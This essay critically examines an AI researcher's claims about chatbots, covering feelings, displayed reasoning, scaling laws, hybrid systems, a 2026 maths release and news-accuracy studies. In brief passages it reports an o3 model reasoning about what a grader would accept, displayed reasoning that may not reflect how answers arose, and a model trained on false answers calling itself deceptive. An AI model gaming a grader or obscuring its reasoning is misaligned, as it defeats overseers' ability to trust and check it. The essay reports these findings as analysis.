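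Chatbots' statements about their own feelings do not help to decide the matter, because chatbots learned from an enormous quantity of text in which people describe theirs. Karger is probably right about today's chatbots, but he says "cannot" about machines in general, including ones that nobody has built yet. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that present systems show no good sign of feeling. That is enough to justify recycling an old server, but not to establish that no machine could ever have a moral claim on anyone.

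## Chatbots, scaling and the demand for reliable AI

Karger's practical complaint about chatbots is that nobody takes responsibility for what they produce. A person who asserts something claims that it is true, expects the listener to agree and must give reasons if asked. In the 2025 article, Karger added that speakers are liable for their assertions, intellectually and possibly by contract. In *The Brain is not the Benchmark*, Karger (2026) described a chatbot's output as only a supposition. It may be true, but a user who asks the chatbot for reasons just gets more text that is likely to fit.

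Michael Franke, a linguist in Tübingen, made a similar point at a press briefing in August 2025, recorded in Science Media Center Germany's *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025). He said that words commit the speaker, so someone who promises to come to a barbecue and doesn't show up will have to explain why. Franke did not rule out that developers could get a machine to behave like this by extending present methods.

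The distinction combines the question of who is responsible for a statement with the question of how often such statements are true. Karger's own model of a trustworthy machine is the pocket calculator, which asserts nothing and gives no reasons. A company could also take responsibility for its chatbot's answers, much as a publisher does for a reference book. So the lack of a speaker behind a chatbot's answers matters less than Karger suggests. Reasons matter because they let people check a statement when they don't know how reliable its source is.

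### Using AI where you can judge the result

Karger considers dictation software safe because users know what they said and see at once whether the program got it right. He considers machine translation suitable only for people who can assess the translation. Most people understand a foreign language better than they speak it, so a German who reads English well can have a program write an English letter and then judge the result. Karger accepts a chatbot as a teacher only for learners who want to refresh knowledge they already have.

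That is sensible for the letter but too strict as a general rule. A slightly wrong menu translation does little harm to a tourist who cannot read Japanese, unless the tourist has a nut allergy. People can also often check an answer they could not have found themselves, for example by running a program or putting a solution back into the equation. A better rule would depend on how much harm an error would do and whether a person or another program can easily catch it.

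By 2026 Karger doubted that users would follow such advice at all, because it means going to the sources and doing the research they turned to a chatbot to avoid. The available figures support him. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In a BBC survey, just over a third of British adults said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

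### The displayed "thinking process"

Some chatbots show running text labelled "thinking" before they answer. In a 2025 article, Karger calls this "an act of disinformation", because the system does not think and the display only entertains the user.

Whether the label is false depends on what one means by thinking. Researchers can test whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. A reasoning model generates the text before its answer, and each word becomes part of the input for the words that follow, so the text can affect the answer, much as notes on paper help with long division. But most of the computation happens inside the network, and the model may write a justification for an answer it would have given anyway. One test is to add a hint to the question that changes the model's answer, then check whether the text mentions the hint.

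The o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues, described above, count against the charge of mere entertainment. The model wrote about what the grader would accept, and no company would display such reasoning to please its customers. It is unclear from a single transcript how often written reasoning is this informative, and it may become less informative. Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group on AI ethics in Stuttgart, told the same briefing that reinforcement learning can lead models to stop reasoning in English and develop signs of their own. "Disinformation" is therefore too strong a word, but users would be unwise to treat the displayed reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer.

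### The scaling hypothesis

Karger blames much of the confusion about AI on marketing, saying that companies try to outdo one another every quarter and so raise unrealistic expectations among users and investors. In January 2026 he wrote that the 70-year-old field of AI was 55 years behind its goals, but he did not explain how he arrived at that number.

Karger mainly criticises the scaling hypothesis. He accepts that more data and computing power have made AI much better, but objects to the assumption that performance will keep growing in proportion to them until machines overtake people, with money as the only obstacle. In support, he quotes the 2024 interim international report on AI safety, in which some experts considered common sense and flexible models of the world to be unsolved problems. He quoted the interim report again in January 2026, a year after the final version appeared.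 *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (DFKI, 2025) records that DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger, contributed to the final version as Germany's representative.

Proportional growth is also not the best version of the hypothesis. Researchers usually describe scaling as a power law with diminishing returns:

L ≈ a × C^(−b)

L is the model's average error in predicting text, C is the computing power used in training, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about 11 percent. Even small gains in prediction can require real abilities. For example, a model can reliably predict the next line of a worked calculation only if it gets the calculation right. The formula does not specify which abilities appear at which error, so both sides can accept it and still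 disagree about the future.

Hagendorff gave the optimistic case at the briefing, a week after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people. He called the disappointment a mood swing, pointed to several years of steady improvement and expected the models' weaknesses to shrink. Scaling had also produced unplanned abilities, such as learning from a few examples. His group had trained a model on false answers, for instance that Berlin is the capital of France. When asked about itself, the model described its behaviour as deceptive, although no training example had covered that. Hagendorff compared machines and brains to aeroplanes and birds, which fly by different mechanisms. If he is right, Karger's list of differences between people and machines does not set an upper limit on what machines can do.

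The view of Holger Hoos, an AI researcher in Aachen, was closer to Karger's. He saw no way for scaling or gradual improvement to give language models rigorous logical reasoning. He said that specialised symbolic systems already do this far better than teams of people, and that chip makers depend on them to ensure that hardware works correctly. Franke doubted the flexibility of language models. A small one trained on chess moves can learn the position of the pieces and the legal moves. But Franke thought it would need almost complete retraining to handle a newly invented piece, whose moves a person can learn from two or three examples. Hagendorff was not sure that this was still true.

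### The hybrid remedy and the calculator

As a remedy, Karger proposes dividing the work between a language model and symbolic methods. The language model breaks the user's request into parts. Symbolic methods then draw the conclusions and verify them using knowledge graphs, which store facts as explicit links between things. Finally, the language model puts the result into words.

Suppose a 17-year-old asks whether they can vote in the next German federal election. The language model turns the question into a query with the user's age and the type of election. The knowledge graph supplies the minimum age of 18, a logic program compares the two numbers, and the language model tells the user they cannot vote. Anyone can inspect the rule and the comparison. But symbolic methods guarantee only that the conclusion follows from the inputs. If the user turns 18 a week before election day, the answer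 is wrong because the language model passed on their current age instead of their age on election day.

Karger wants such systems to be as dependable as the calculator on which people work out whether they can afford a mortgage. This is a demanding standard for any task with many steps. If each of twenty steps succeeds 99 percent of the time, and a failure at one step does not affect the others, the chance that all twenty succeed is

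0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one attempt in five fails. For the chain to succeed 99 percent of the time, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts. If a checker catches nine out of ten errors and the system then repeats the step correctly, the failure rate per step falls to about 0.1 percent and the chain succeeds about 98 percent of the time. This is the best argument for Karger's remedy, and it doesn't depend on whether machines understand anything.

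### Mathematics in October 2026

Mathematics has since provided a test of both his diagnosis and his remedy. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That was roughly one in eleven of the problems the company had given it, which numbered about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "The beginning, not the completion", quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

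Nine months earlier Karger had written that language models produce plausible word sequences and "cannot reason conceptually". He defined reason as the ability to draw conclusions from principles, which people experience as an inner dialogue. A proof is a chain of conclusions drawn from principles, so the model reasons by the first half of his definition. Only the second half, about conscious experience, still excludes it, and that doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. The results also count against Hoos's doubts about logical reasoning. They are weaker evidence that scale alone is enough, since outsiders cannot tell how much of the unreleased model's ability comes from size and how much from new training methods.

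A computer can check a proof if the theorem and every step of the argument are written in a formal language such as Lean. A program tests whether each step follows by fixed rules and rejects the proof if one does not. People still need to check that the formal theorem matches what the mathematicians meant, but they no longer have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

A language model paired with such a program is a hybrid system, but it divides the work differently from the one Karger wanted. He wanted symbolic methods to draw and verify the conclusions, and the language model to handle the input and the wording. In this pairing, the neural network finds the argument and the symbolic program only checks it. In 2024 Karger had written that a neural network's result "can be accepted or validated, but not verified", because nobody can reconstruct how the network produced it. But a proof checker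 can verify a proof without a record of how the network found it. Karger was right to want a symbolic check but underestimated what a network could contribute.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. That is a small share of the 722, but it counts only errors found within a day. If the proofs had been completely formalized, the checker would have rejected the false step.

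### Everyday facts

News has no equivalent of a proof checker. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is one of the largest international studies of how chatbots handle news. The EBU was still citing it in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 real audience questions to the free versions of four AI assistants. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and added slant. They did not know which assistant had written which answer, according to DW (2025). They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 percent, and 20 percent of answers had significant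 problems with accuracy.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini therefore raised the average substantially. The rate of significant issues also varied by question. Excluding sourcing problems, it was 9 percent for answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47 percent for answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which kept changing. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, which supports Karger's complaint that chatbots promise an answer to everything.

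The figures need some caution because the broadcasters compete with the assistants they were judging. The questions also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have made good sourcing harder. The models are also old by now. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 percent in the BBC's first round, published in February 2025, to 37 percent in its part of the larger study.

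Chatbots have done better in more recent tests. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of them. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, but that some chatbots gave outdated information as current or presented the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Logic alone would not fix this, because correct deductions from outdated rules still produce outdated answers.

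The broadcasters also did not compare chatbots with what people would otherwise use. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, did so by putting 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Karger's advice to go to the sources is still sound for careful readers, but a chatbot may be the better choice for someone who would only have glanced at a page of search results.

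### The 600-million-euro proposal

In a January 2026 article, Karger argues for making chatbots reliable rather than relying on people to treat them critically. Germany had over 60 million eligible voters in 2025, so teaching them all to do this at ten euros a head would cost more than €600 million, and it might not work. He would rather have Germany put €600 million into research on reliable AI through a public-private partnership, and spend it mainly on people. Preparation was to start in April 2026 and the work itself in January 2027. The partnership was to have a system that gives "demonstrably correct answers" by December 2028, in time for the 2029 federal election.

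The sum is the price of an imaginary information campaign. Karger admits that nobody can say exactly what the research would cost, so the figure mostly makes the comparison memorable. Spread over the two and three-quarter years of the plan, it comes to about €218 million a year, more than two and a half times DFKI's estimated volume for 2022. DFKI would be an obvious candidate for some of the money. Krüger, who is at Karger's own institute and so not an independent voice, had already said in January 2025 that hybrid systems could greatly improve reliability, and had called for more investment in safety-relevant technology.

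It is unclear whether any ministry or company has taken up the plan. The date for starting preparations has passed without any known announcement that they have begun.

The deadline also looks optimistic for someone who criticises exaggerated promises. A calculator works because arithmetic has fixed rules and the user supplies the numbers. Only some election questions are similar. A program could check who may vote, how a party voted in parliament or whether the sums in a manifesto add up, if somebody keeps the data current. It could also flag two contradictory pledges, once someone has agreed on what each pledge means, but politicians often leave that vague. Karger also wants voters to learn whether a statement is "superficial" or unsuitable for the development of the community, yet earlier in the same article he treats such judgments as opinion. A project that answered only the checkable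 questions would have a better chance of meeting his standard by 2029.
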